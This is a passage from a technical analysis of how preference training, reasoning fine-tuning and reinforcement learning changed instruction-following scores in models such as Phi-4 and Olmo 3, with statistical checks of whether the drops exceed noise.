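This could explain a fall in adherence after the GPT-4o round, but not after the single-token round, where no judge rewarded detail and both answers in a reasoning pair were one token long. A single token can still lead to a longer solution, and training a model on maths can affect how it writes elsewhere. If the single-token pairs did reduce adherence, they probably did so through side effects like these.

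Both rounds also included data that taught the model to decline unsafe requests and questions it couldn't answer. This data made up only 1% of the pairs in one round and 5% in the other, so it is unlikely to have caused the fall in IFEval.

### Whether the fall is larger than noise

The 3.2-point fall on IFEval is about 1.1 standard errors if the two scores are independent, well short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. By the same calculation, the 8.8-point rise on GPQA is only about 1.8 standard errors, because the version Microsoft used has 198 questions. The evidence that reasoning improved is stronger than the evidence that instruction following got worse, because scores on several other reasoning tests also rose.

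A paired comparison would be more sensitive, but no prompt-by-prompt results for the Phi-4 checkpoints appear to be public. The net loss of 17 prompts would be statistically significant if no more than 75 prompts (14%) had switched between pass and fail.

It is hard to guess whether the real number was above or below that. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, gives a rough comparison from a different kind of change. He ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with and without a thinking trace, keeping the weights the same. Between 10% and 20% of prompts changed outcome, although overall scores moved by less than four points. Phi-4's fall would be 2.3 standard errors if 10% of prompts had changed outcome, and 1.6 if 20% had.

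The two models with a single round of DPO both scored 63.0. Microsoft trained them separately on different pairs, so the agreement makes an unlucky training run a less likely explanation for the fall. But the two falls aren't independent, because both are measured from the same SFT score. If the SFT model happened to do well on these 541 prompts, both DPO models would appear to have got worse. Even if all three scores had independent errors, averaging the two DPO results would reduce the standard error of the fall only from 2.9 to 2.5 points. The models also answered the same prompts, so the second result adds little evidence about how either would do on others.

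The score after both rounds doesn't add much either. If each kind of pair independently lowered the score by three points, one might expect about 60 after both, but the score was again 63.0. The two rounds may have harmed answers to the same prompts, or the SFT score may have been a little high by chance. The three equal scores could also come from different sets of failures.

Phi-4 may well have lost a little adherence after DPO, but its scores don't prove it. It is clearer that DPO did not produce a large gain in adherence, even though the model's ArenaHard score rose by almost 19 points. Ai2's Olmo 3 Think, which was trained separately, also lost adherence after DPO, which is better evidence of a real effect than Phi-4's scores alone.

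### Microsoft's explanation for the low score

Abdin and colleagues write that the IFEval result "reveals a real weakness of our model", whereas they dismissed the one on DROP. They say Phi-4 has trouble following instructions strictly, such as those that specify table formats, bullet structures or exact stylistic constraints. They attribute this partly to synthetic training data that focused on question answering and reasoning, and they expect targeted data to improve instruction following significantly.

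This is a better explanation for Phi-4's low score than for the drop after DPO. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model of the same size, scored 78.7 in Microsoft's comparison, 15.7 points above the released Phi-4. Phi-4 was already 12.5 points behind after SFT, so DPO can account for at most about a fifth of the gap.

Later measurements support the low figure for the released model. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists Phi-4 at 62.1 under prompt-level strict scoring, and Microsoft obtained 62.3 in a later evaluation. Neither evaluation covers the SFT checkpoint, so the estimate of the fall still depends on the original table.

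Microsoft applied the proposed remedy to its next small model, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-Mini. According to *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), developers generated a large amount of instruction-following data to improve on its predecessor, Phi-3.5-Mini. They also changed the pre-training data and the vocabulary, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of the instruction data.

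The Phi-4 team's priorities may also have mattered, because a team that selects mainly for reasoning has less incentive to reject a training mix that lowers instruction adherence by a few points. The team chose data mixtures and training settings using PhiBench, an internal benchmark that covers a range of skills but emphasises reasoning. The model's PhiBench score rose from 48.2 to 56.2 over the two rounds of DPO. By contrast, Ai2 included IFEval among the benchmarks it used to develop Tülu 3.

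### Phi-4-reasoning

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes two reasoning models that Microsoft built on the finished Phi-4 and released in April 2025. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by giving Phi-4 another round of SFT. The training data were answers with long thinking traces, which OpenAI's o3-mini generated for more than 1.4 million prompts, mostly on science, maths, coding and safety. Microsoft then made Phi-4-reasoning-plus by running GRPO for 90 steps on about 6,400 maths problems.

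| Model | IFEval, strict |
|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 62.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning (after reasoning SFT) | 83.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (after GRPO) | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 91.5 |

Each figure is the average of three runs. Reasoning SFT raised the score by 21.1 points, or about 114 prompts, which is eight standard errors even if the scores are independent. GRPO added 1.5 points, or eight prompts, which is small enough to be noise.

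Reasoning accuracy also rose, by more than 50 points on AIME 2025, a maths competition, and on OmniMath, a set of olympiad-level problems. Because the same model made large gains on both IFEval and reasoning, the results are strong evidence against the idea that a 14-billion-parameter model must give up exact adherence to reason better.

GRPO produced only a small change. Its reward covered mathematical correctness, response length, repetition and the format of the thinking trace, but did not cover constraints of the kind in IFEval. Optimising this reward did not noticeably damage adherence, although 90 steps is a short run.

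Senthil Kumar's results make it unlikely that the thinking trace alone produced the gain from SFT, even though a model can use the trace to plan three bullets or check for commas before answering. Turning thinking on lowered prompt-level strict accuracy by 0.6 to 3.5 points in the Qwen3 models. In four Tencent Hunyuan models, the change ranged from zero to a gain of 3.3 points. Thinking generally helped with constraints that require counting or coordinating parts of an answer and hurt with those that depend on an exact local form, such as avoiding commas, so the effects partly cancelled out. Phi-4 might have benefited more because it started with weaker adherence, but its gain of 21 points is far outside this range.

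Imitating o3-mini is a more likely cause, since o3-mini itself scores 91.5 on IFEval. Training on its answers may have taught Phi-4 to follow prompts more closely, even though few of the training prompts were about formatting. Some of the maths data also required a short final answer in a consistent form. Leaked test questions may also have contributed, because Abdin and colleagues don't list IFEval among the benchmarks they screened for in the training data. However, the training prompts were mainly about other subjects, so direct copies are unlikely to explain much of the gain.

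This later rise doesn't show that DPO was harmless in the original Phi-4, because a large gain from o3-mini's answers could easily hide a three-point loss. The team also tried reasoning SFT on Phi-4 as it was before chat training and DPO. The resulting model did about as well on reasoning benchmarks and slightly worse on safety. An IFEval score for that model would help show whether Phi-4's earlier post-training had any lasting effect on adherence.

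## Olmo 3 Think, where adherence fell after DPO and recovered under reinforcement learning

Phi-4's three-point fall on IFEval could be noise, but a similar fall in Olmo 3 Think is much better documented. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from Ai2 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think versions, which write a long thinking trace before each answer, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, with the following scores after each stage.

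| Benchmark | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO | 32B, RLVR | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO | 7B, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

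At both model sizes, DPO lowered scores on IFEval and IFBench and raised them on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a five-point gain means little by itself, but scores on AIME 2024 and on logic puzzles rose too. But the 7B model's MATH score fell by two points, and that score usually varies by only about a quarter of a point between runs.

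Precise instruction following in the Think models improved overall during post-training but fell after DPO, although Ettinger and colleagues write that it "increases across post-training stages".

### Whether the falls are larger than noise

The evaluation settings list the IFEval metric only as "custom". If the scores are prompt-level, like Tülu 3's, the falls are about 18 prompts at 32B and 11 at 7B. If we take the standard error of a single score as a rough guide to the paired error, the 32B fall is about two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 7B fall is a little over one.

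The 32B figure is also in some doubt. A summary table in the same report shows the model's score falling from 83.7 to 82.3, a difference of only 8 prompts and less than one standard error. Ettinger and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The IFBench scores are the same in both tables.

The team measured how much scores vary between repeated runs by evaluating 14 models three times each. On IFEval the standard deviation averaged 0.88 points, among the three highest in the suite. The 7B scores are means of three runs, so each has a run-to-run standard error of about $0.88/\sqrt{3} = 0.51$ points, and the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.72. The 2.0-point fall is 2.8 times that. The 7B model therefore very probably does worse on these 541 prompts after DPO, but it might not on others.

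After DPO, the 32B model passed about 8 fewer IFBench prompts and the 7B model about 5 fewer, with each drop smaller than one standard error. All four scores fell, which is stronger evidence than any one fall, but the results aren't independent because both models answered the same prompts and trained on similar preference data.

The development runs are stronger evidence. After DPO on the same kind of pairs, an earlier 7B Think checkpoint fell from 79.7 to 75.2 on IFEval, and a 7B model that answers without a thinking trace fell from 83.2 to 78.6. These drops of 24 and 25 prompts are about 2.5 and 2.7 standard errors. With so many results in the same direction, the loss is much more likely to be real than due to chance.

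### How delta learning makes preference pairs

Ettinger and colleagues created the preference data with delta learning because further SFT on thinking traces from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model from Alibaba, made their model worse. Tülu 3's method of having a judge compare answers from many models was also less suitable, since few open models with thinking traces existed.

Delta learning pairs each answer from the strong model with one from a much weaker model. Here Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, about a fiftieth of its size, wrote every rejected one. The label depends only on which model wrote the answer, with no judge or verifier involved. The method assumes that the quality gap between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which introduced the idea, reports that preference training can succeed even when the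 chosen answer is weak.

The DPO gradient suggests why this could work. As a simplification, suppose that the chosen answer's gradient is $s + c_w$ and the rejected answer's is $s + c_l$. The shared part $s$ is the pull towards whatever the two Qwen models have in common, such as their phrasing, and the other parts come from the quality of the reasoning. SFT on the chosen answer follows $s + c_w$, so it also pulls the model towards Qwen's habits. DPO follows the difference:

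$$(s + c_w) - (s + c_l) = c_w - c_l$$

Whatever the good and bad reasoning have in common cancels out, leaving the contrast between them. If Olmo already writes better answers than Qwen in some respect, it would lose that advantage by imitating Qwen, but might keep it under DPO.

The team compared SFT and DPO on a development version of the 7B Think model.

| Model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Average of ten tests |
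|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 | 35.1 |
| Olmo 7B before this step | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 70.3 |
| Olmo 7B after SFT on the chosen answers | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.5 |
| Olmo 7B after DPO on the pairs | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 72.9 |

On AIME 2025, SFT lowered the score by 6.0 points and DPO raised it by 7.5, as delta learning would predict. IFEval fell by 3.7 points under SFT and 4.5 under DPO, a difference of only about four prompts. The rejected answers therefore had almost no effect on exact adherence, despite their large effect on reasoning.

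This makes the DPO loss a less likely cause of the fall in adherence. If adherence fell because DPO suppressed the rejected answers, for example through likelihood displacement, it should not have fallen after SFT on the chosen answers alone. The cause seems more likely to be something about the chosen answers or training on this mixture of prompts, although the two falls could have different causes.

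### Constraints that nobody checked

The final Think preference mix had 200,000 prompts, of which 22,851 (11%) came from sets written for precise instruction following. The 7B model trained on 150,000 pairs. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chosen answers by topic and removed those in which the model referred to itself as something other than Olmo. They left the rejected answers unfiltered because a wrong answer can be a useful contrast. They do not describe checking whether the chosen answers met the constraints.

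The SFT stage used stricter filtering. About 359,000 of the 7B model's 2.27 million SFT examples (16%) were precise instruction-following prompts. QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, wrote the answers, and the team kept only those that passed the verifiers. In a small SFT experiment on an older model, adding up to 100,000 of these examples raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4. Moving from verified answers to DPO answers that may not have met their constraints could explain at least part of the fall after DPO. This is an inference that the team did not test.

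QwQ-32B, a strong model, probably broke a constraint in about half of one set of answers to such prompts. Filtering cut the set from 286,003 answers to 135,851. The filters with published figures removed less than 2%, so verification probably removed most of the other discarded answers. Qwen3 32B may have failed at a similar rate on the comparable prompts in the preference data.

Even so, the labels should favour compliance on balance, because the larger Qwen model follows instructions better than the smaller one. If the two models passed and failed prompts independently, their IFEval scores imply that the pairs would divide roughly as follows.

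| Chosen and rejected answers | On prompts like IFEval's | On problems like AIME 2025's |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen answer passes | 33% | 60% |
| Only the rejected answer passes | 8% | 4% |
| Both pass or both fail | 59% | 35% |

For instance, the first figure is $0.874 \times (1 - 0.623) = 0.33$. Hard prompts tend to be hard for both models, so the true share of reversed labels is probably lower. Even so, the contrast in adherence is much weaker than the contrast in mathematical reasoning, and only about a tenth of the pairs came from the precise instruction-following sets.

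If both models put commas in their descriptions of Lisbon, for example, the pair provides no training signal about commas. Weak or missing contrasts like this explain why adherence might not improve, but they don't fully explain why it fell.

The thinking traces dilute the signal further. The team used Tülu 3's length-normalised loss, which averages the log-ratio over every token in a response. If the model thinks for 2,000 tokens and then writes a 40-token description of Lisbon, the description makes up about 2% of that average. The verifier checks only the description, because the evaluation removes the trace before scoring. Most of the training signal therefore concerns how the model reasons, which is better suited to maths than to constraints such as a ban on commas.

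Tülu 3 also had many non-compliant chosen answers, yet its 8B model gained eight points on IFEval. One important difference is that the rejected answers in Tülu 3's Persona IF data broke a constraint by design. The Olmo 3 Think mix reused 3,486 of the Persona IF prompts but with new answers from the two Qwen models, which removed this deliberate contrast. Tülu 3 8B also started from a lower IFEval score, so it had more room to improve.

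A direct test would be to run the verifiers on both answers to every precise instruction-following prompt, keep only the pairs in which the chosen answer passes and the rejected one fails, and repeat DPO. If the IFEval score still fell, unchecked labels would not be the main cause.

### The Instruct models and judge-labelled pairs

The Olmo 3 Instruct models answer without a thinking trace, and DPO didn't lower their adherence overall.

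| Model | Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Instruct 7B | IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Instruct 32B | IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Instruct 32B | IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

IFEval scores changed by about two prompts in either direction after DPO. IFBench scores rose at both model sizes, and the 32B gain of 6.6 points, or 20 prompts, is about 2.4 standard errors. Some training prompts had constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues' work that were not in IFEval, which may have helped on IFBench.

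DPO also raised AIME 2025 scores from 7.2 to 20.4 in the 7B model and from 8.2 to 23.3 in the 32B model. Both had much more room for improvement than the Think models. Still, preference training can evidently improve mathematical reasoning substantially without lowering IFEval scores.

The Instruct preference data had about 260,000 prompts, 16% of them from precise instruction-following sets. It included delta pairs, which the same two Qwen models wrote without thinking traces. For the other pairs, four models answered each prompt and GPT-4.1 rated the answers, using the same kind of judge prompts as Tülu 3, which include a rating for instruction following. The highest-rated answer became the chosen one and the lowest-rated became the rejected one.

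In their first attempt at the judged pairs, the team upgraded the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and used newer models to write the answers, but the average score was no better than with the preference data for OLMo 2, their previous model family. They suspected that the new models were all so capable that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. They therefore had weaker models write two of the four answers, and used the worst answer as the rejected one instead of any lower-rated answer.

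They compared the different datasets by running DPO from one 7B development checkpoint.

| Preference data | IFEval | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 83.2 | 65.5 | 23.8 | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 preference data | 84.5 | 71.3 | 35.2 | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs, first version | 80.8 | 72.2 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Judged pairs, with answers from weak models | 81.9 | 71.6 | 44.4 | 56.3 |
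| Judged pairs, with the worst answer rejected as well | 82.3 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 57.4 |
| Delta pairs only | 78.6 | 79.1 | 46.1 | 57.6 |
| Delta pairs and judged pairs | 83.0 | 80.0 | 49.8 | 60.4 |

Delta pairs alone gave the lowest IFEval score in the table. Adding judged pairs raised it to within one prompt of the SFT model's score, and the MATH score stayed just as high. This is the best evidence that the delta pairs, rather than DPO itself, lowered adherence in Olmo 3. It also suggests that mixing in pairs whose labels take account of instruction following could remedy the drop.

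The comparison doesn't show why the judged pairs helped. The judge's instruction-following rating is an obvious candidate, but answers from a wide range of models may also have helped, and it isn't clear whether the combined dataset was larger than the others. None of the datasets clearly raised the IFEval score. The best result, with the OLMo 2 data, was 1.3 points above the SFT model's, a difference of seven prompts.

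Another set of development runs counts against the simplest version of the unchecked-constraints explanation, in which pairs with unchecked constraints actively teach the model to break rules. Ettinger and colleagues tried eleven prompt mixes to find the best balance of subjects, and all eleven lowered IFEval from the SFT score of 82.1, by 2.8 to 8.0 points. If this version were right, leaving out the instruction-following prompts should have made the drop smaller. Instead, the score was lower without them, at 75.2 compared with 79.3 for the baseline mix.

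But leaving out other subjects lowered the IFEval score by a similar amount, to 75.8 without the coding prompts and 74.7 without the safety prompts, so the instruction-following prompts had no special protective effect. Some of these models also got much worse at coding. One fell from 70.0 to 38.6 on HumanEvalPlus, so a more general problem may have lowered the IFEval scores too. The team doesn't specify whether these runs used delta pairs, judged pairs or both.

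The final Instruct models differ from the Think models in more than their judged pairs. Their preference data included multi-turn conversations, and for chat prompts the team removed pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. Before this filter, the chosen answer was usually longer, by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the delta pairs, which could easily teach a model to exceed length limits. The team describes no such filter for the Think data and notes that longer responses help with reasoning.

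Thinking data did not harm the Instruct models at the SFT stage. Another 7B development model scored 84.7 on IFEval when its Instruct training began from the Think SFT checkpoint, and 81.0 when it didn't.

### Recovery under reinforcement learning

In the Think models, RLVR more than reversed the fall. IFEval rose by 8.4 points at 32B and 12.3 at 7B, and IFBench rose by about 13 points at both sizes, all well above noise.

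The training set had about 105,000 prompts, of which 30,186 (29%) included up to five verifiable constraints. The remaining prompts covered maths, coding and general chat, with an LLM judge scoring the chat answers. A response to a constrained prompt earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise. Unlike DPO on the delta pairs, this method rewards exact adherence directly. The reward depends only on the final result, however long the thinking trace is.

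The 32B model improved further with more training. Ai2 says it resumed the run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

| Olmo Think 32B | Training steps | IFEval | IFBench | AIME 2025 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | – | 80.6 | 34.4 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 750 | 89.0 | 47.6 | 72.5 | 74.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 2,300 | 93.8 | 68.1 | 78.1 | 69.1 |

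The extra steps raised the IFBench score by 20.5 points, or about 61 prompts. The finished model scored far above Qwen3 32B, which generated the chosen answers used in its DPO training. Qwen3 32B scored 86.5 on IFEval and 37.3 on IFBench in the same evaluation. Olmo's scores had not fully levelled off when the team stopped training for lack of computing power.

These gains don't show that the model follows every kind of instruction equally well, because the training constraints included IFEval's own types and IFTrain types that partly resemble IFBench's. The AlpacaEval 2 score for chat quality also fell as adherence rose, losing all 9.5 points that DPO had added and returning to its SFT level of 69.1.

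Chat quality fell less than it did when Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded constraints alone, probably in part because Olmo 3 trained on a mixture of prompts. In a smaller experiment on the 7B SFT model, reinforcement learning on constraints alone raised IFEval but lowered AlpacaEval. With the full mixture, IFEval rose by a similar amount and AlpacaEval stayed high. Pyatkin and colleagues had combined adherence and chat quality in the reward for each answer, which removed much of the gain in adherence. Olmo 3 used separate prompts for the two goals, so an answer to a constraint prompt couldn't lose reward for its style.

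### Whether the dip was worth accepting

Adherence recovered under reinforcement learning, so the model might have ended up with better adherence if the team had skipped DPO. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7B Think model, starting from both the SFT and the DPO checkpoints.

| Training | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
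| SFT | 77.9 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 75.9 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 72.7 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 82.8 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 82.3 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 74.1 |

On IFEval, the two models finished half a point apart, a difference of about three prompts and well within noise. The DPO-trained model gained slightly more from RLVR, which erased nearly all of its earlier deficit. It also scored higher on eight of the ten tests and averaged 2.2 points higher. A developer who plans to run reinforcement learning with constraint rewards anyway could reasonably accept the dip after DPO in exchange for better reasoning, but one who stopped after DPO would be left with the lower adherence.

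The report's training curves support the choice of the DPO checkpoint on other grounds. On AlpacaEval, that model started ahead and kept its lead. On OMEGA, a set of maths problems that RLVR targeted directly, both models finished about level. IFEval seems to follow the same pattern as OMEGA, as would be expected, since its constraint types were also in the RLVR training data.

DPO gave no lasting advantage in adherence, though. In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment with Tülu 3 8B, by contrast, GRPO led to an IFEval score 3.9 points higher when it followed DPO. Tülu 3's DPO stage had improved adherence, so the benefit of DPO before reinforcement learning may depend on what the model learned from the preference pairs.

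The results after RLVR come from a single evaluation run. The table also omits IFBench, so DPO could have had a lasting effect on unfamiliar constraints that the table doesn't show. The final 7B model, which trained for 1,400 steps, reached 88.2 on IFEval, so both models in the comparison probably still had room to improve, and their scores might have diverged with longer training.

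## Whether reasoning training lowers adherence without preference pairs

The preference pairs used to train Phi-4 and Olmo 3 Think mostly rewarded better reasoning, so the models' lower IFEval scores after DPO could come from DPO itself or from training a model to reason. Models that learned to reason without preference pairs help separate these two possible causes. Some of them lost far more adherence than Phi-4 or Olmo 3 Think did, although part of the measured loss may come from how researchers scored long answers.

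### Chat models retrained to reason

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the IFEval scores of three reasoning models with those of the chat models they came from. Developers had trained each reasoning model using SFT on long thinking traces, without preference pairs.

| Chat model | Reasoning model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Prompts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
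| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4 | 78.7 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | 81.0 | 58.0 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0 | 57.1 | 124 |

These are prompt-level strict scores. Even the smallest drop is more than five standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. The chat models had already learned to follow instructions, and the new training data probably contained few constraints, so the models may have lost some of that skill.

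Reasoning SFT doesn't always have this effect. Phi-4 started from a much lower score, which rose after SFT on o3-mini's traces.

### Constraints attached to maths problems

Fu and colleagues also built MathIF, a benchmark that tests adherence while a model solves maths problems. It has 420 problems, from primary-school sums to competition questions. The 15 constraints resemble IFEval's and cover word limits, keywords, response language, letter case, bullet points, commas, and fixed openings or endings. A third of the problems have one constraint, a third two and a third three. The team filtered out incompatible combinations and checked by hand that the constraints didn't contradict the problems.

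Suppose the problem about the 80-euro coat comes with two constraints, to use no commas and to end with "Any other questions?" A model correctly answers 75 euros and ends with the right phrase, but uses a comma. It scores 0 on hard accuracy, which requires every constraint to be met, and 0.5 on soft accuracy, which is the share of constraints met. The comma doesn't affect correctness, which is scored separately from the constraints.

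Of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B had the highest hard accuracy, at 50.7%. Constraints made most models worse at maths. Correctness fell from 72.6% to 70.0% for Qwen3-32B, and from 52.9% to 31.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and adherence trade off against each other because, in several models, fewer answers were both correct and compliant than met only one of the two criteria. But two unrelated skills could easily produce the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 36% of the constrained problems and complied fully on 22%. If the two were independent, 8% of its answers would be both correct and compliant, 28% only correct and 14% only compliant. Comparing models doesn't suggest a strict trade-off either, because the larger Qwen3 models are among the best at both and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is poor at both.

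### SFT and reinforcement learning on maths

The team's own training runs are better evidence because they compare each model with its starting point. The team used four Qwen2.5 models, apparently pre-trained versions without chat training, and about 40,000 maths problems. For SFT, QwQ-32B wrote solutions with thinking traces, and the team kept 18,000 that were correct and not too long. They ran GRPO both after this SFT and directly on the starting models. GRPO rewarded correct answers, and one variant added a reward of 0.1 for using tags to mark off the reasoning.

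| Starting model | Score | Before | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | GRPO only | GRPO only, with tag reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hard accuracy | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| | Maths average | 1.2 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard accuracy | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| | Maths average | 13.6 | 23.1 | 32.8 | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hard accuracy | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
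| | Maths average | 18.9 | 14.4 | 24.7 | 24.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard accuracy | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| | Maths average | 20.7 | 29.1 | 40.7 | 32.6 | 32.7 |

The maths average covers five separate benchmarks without added constraints. It rose in 15 of the 16 runs, while hard accuracy fell in 15 of the 16.

Only Qwen2.5-7B lost more adherence than noise would explain. It complied fully on 67 of the 420 problems before training, 33 after SFT and 44 after GRPO alone. If we treat the scores as independent, these drops are 3.6 and 2.3 standard errors. For the other three models, the number of problems with full compliance never fell by more than nine, but it was already low before training.

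These models therefore didn't learn to follow constraints by learning maths, and the best of them lost up to half of its compliant answers. Rewarding correctness alone was enough to lower adherence. When Yamashita and colleagues also rewarded following constraints on MathIF, both adherence and correctness rose, so what the reward covers matters more than whether the model is learning maths.

### Longer thinking traces

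Fu and colleagues suspect that long traces are part of the cause, because they put more text between the instruction and the final answer. Answers with longer traces complied less often, but harder problems also lead to longer traces. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73% of GSM8K problems but only 18% of the harder AIME problems.

Adding the word "Wait" whenever DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to end its reasoning lengthened the trace without changing the problem. On GSM8K problems, soft accuracy declined as the number of forced continuations increased from two to eight.

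They also trained this model with GRPO under different length limits. Responses over the limit earned no reward, which encouraged shorter reasoning.

| Length limit in training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Maths average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1 | 39.9 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 35.9 | 40.0 |
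| 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 34.1 | 39.8 |

The shortest limit gave the best adherence and the worst maths performance. The shortest and longest limits differ in hard accuracy by 20 problems, just under two standard errors if the scores are independent.

Adding "Wait" and then repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3%, or by 65 problems. This made the trace slightly longer, so distance from the instruction seems to matter more than length itself. But Qwen3-32B's correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

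*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* reports another remedy that acts on the reasoning trace, by inserting guidance into it. With this guidance, prompt-level loose accuracy on IFEval rose by 4.8 to 8.9 points in four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and by 1.9 points in a fifth, which has 70 billion parameters.

### Asking a model to think first

Reasoning before answering can reduce adherence even without further training. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, 13 of them both with and without a prompt to reason step by step about the constraints. On IFEval, 12 of the 13 met fewer constraints when they reasoned first. The table gives some of the results under instruction-level loose scoring.

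| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 85.6 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 53.0 | 56.4 |

Li and colleagues read the cases where reasoning changed the outcome. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual word-level demands, such as using the letter q six times or exactly 15 capitalised words. It hurt when a model focused on content and neglected a simple rule, for example by exceeding a word limit or adding text after a required ending. Models also broke rules by adding unrequested help, such as an English translation when the prompt allowed only another language.

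One prompt asked for a hotel advertisement without commas and told the model to repeat the request first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed when it answered directly, because it left out the last sentence of the request, which contained a comma. With reasoning, it failed, partly because it followed the repetition instruction more literally and included that sentence.

The team also measured how much attention the models paid to the constraints. In a transformer, the attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. If $C$ is the set of constraint tokens in the prompt, $A$ the set of positions in the final answer, and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ the weight on token $j$ at layer $l$ and position $t$, the average constraint attention is

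$$\bar\beta^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

This average was usually lower when the model had reasoned first. Some drop is unavoidable because the weights at each position add up to one. If a model spread its attention evenly, extending the preceding text from 100 to 400 tokens would cut the weight on each token from 1% to 0.25%. The drop was larger on prompts where reasoning hurt than on those where it helped, especially in early and middle layers. This difference is more informative, but it is still a correlation, and the plots cover only two small models.

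The length of the reasoning trace poorly predicted how much reasoning lowered adherence. The correlation between length and the effect on IFEval scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.15. The two most negative correlations came from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their direction is consistent with MathIF, but length explained only about 3% of the variation.

### Four remedies for prompted reasoning

Li and colleagues tried four ways to reduce the damage:

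- Few-shot prompting added corrected examples to the prompt.
- Self-reflection had the model check its answer and revise it if necessary.
- Self-selective reasoning let the model decide whether to reason at all.
- Classifier-selective reasoning left that decision to a separate classifier, trained for each model on half of the prompts and tested on the rest.

| Method | Mean IFEval score, 13 models | Models that beat reasoning first | Models that beat a direct answer |
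|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.8 | 12 | – |
| Reasoning first | 58.2 | – | 1 |
| Few-shot | 49.3 | 6 | 2 |
| Self-reflection | 62.4 | 10 | 7 |
| Self-selective | 57.5 | 9 | 1 |
| Classifier-selective | 63.1 | 11 | 3 |

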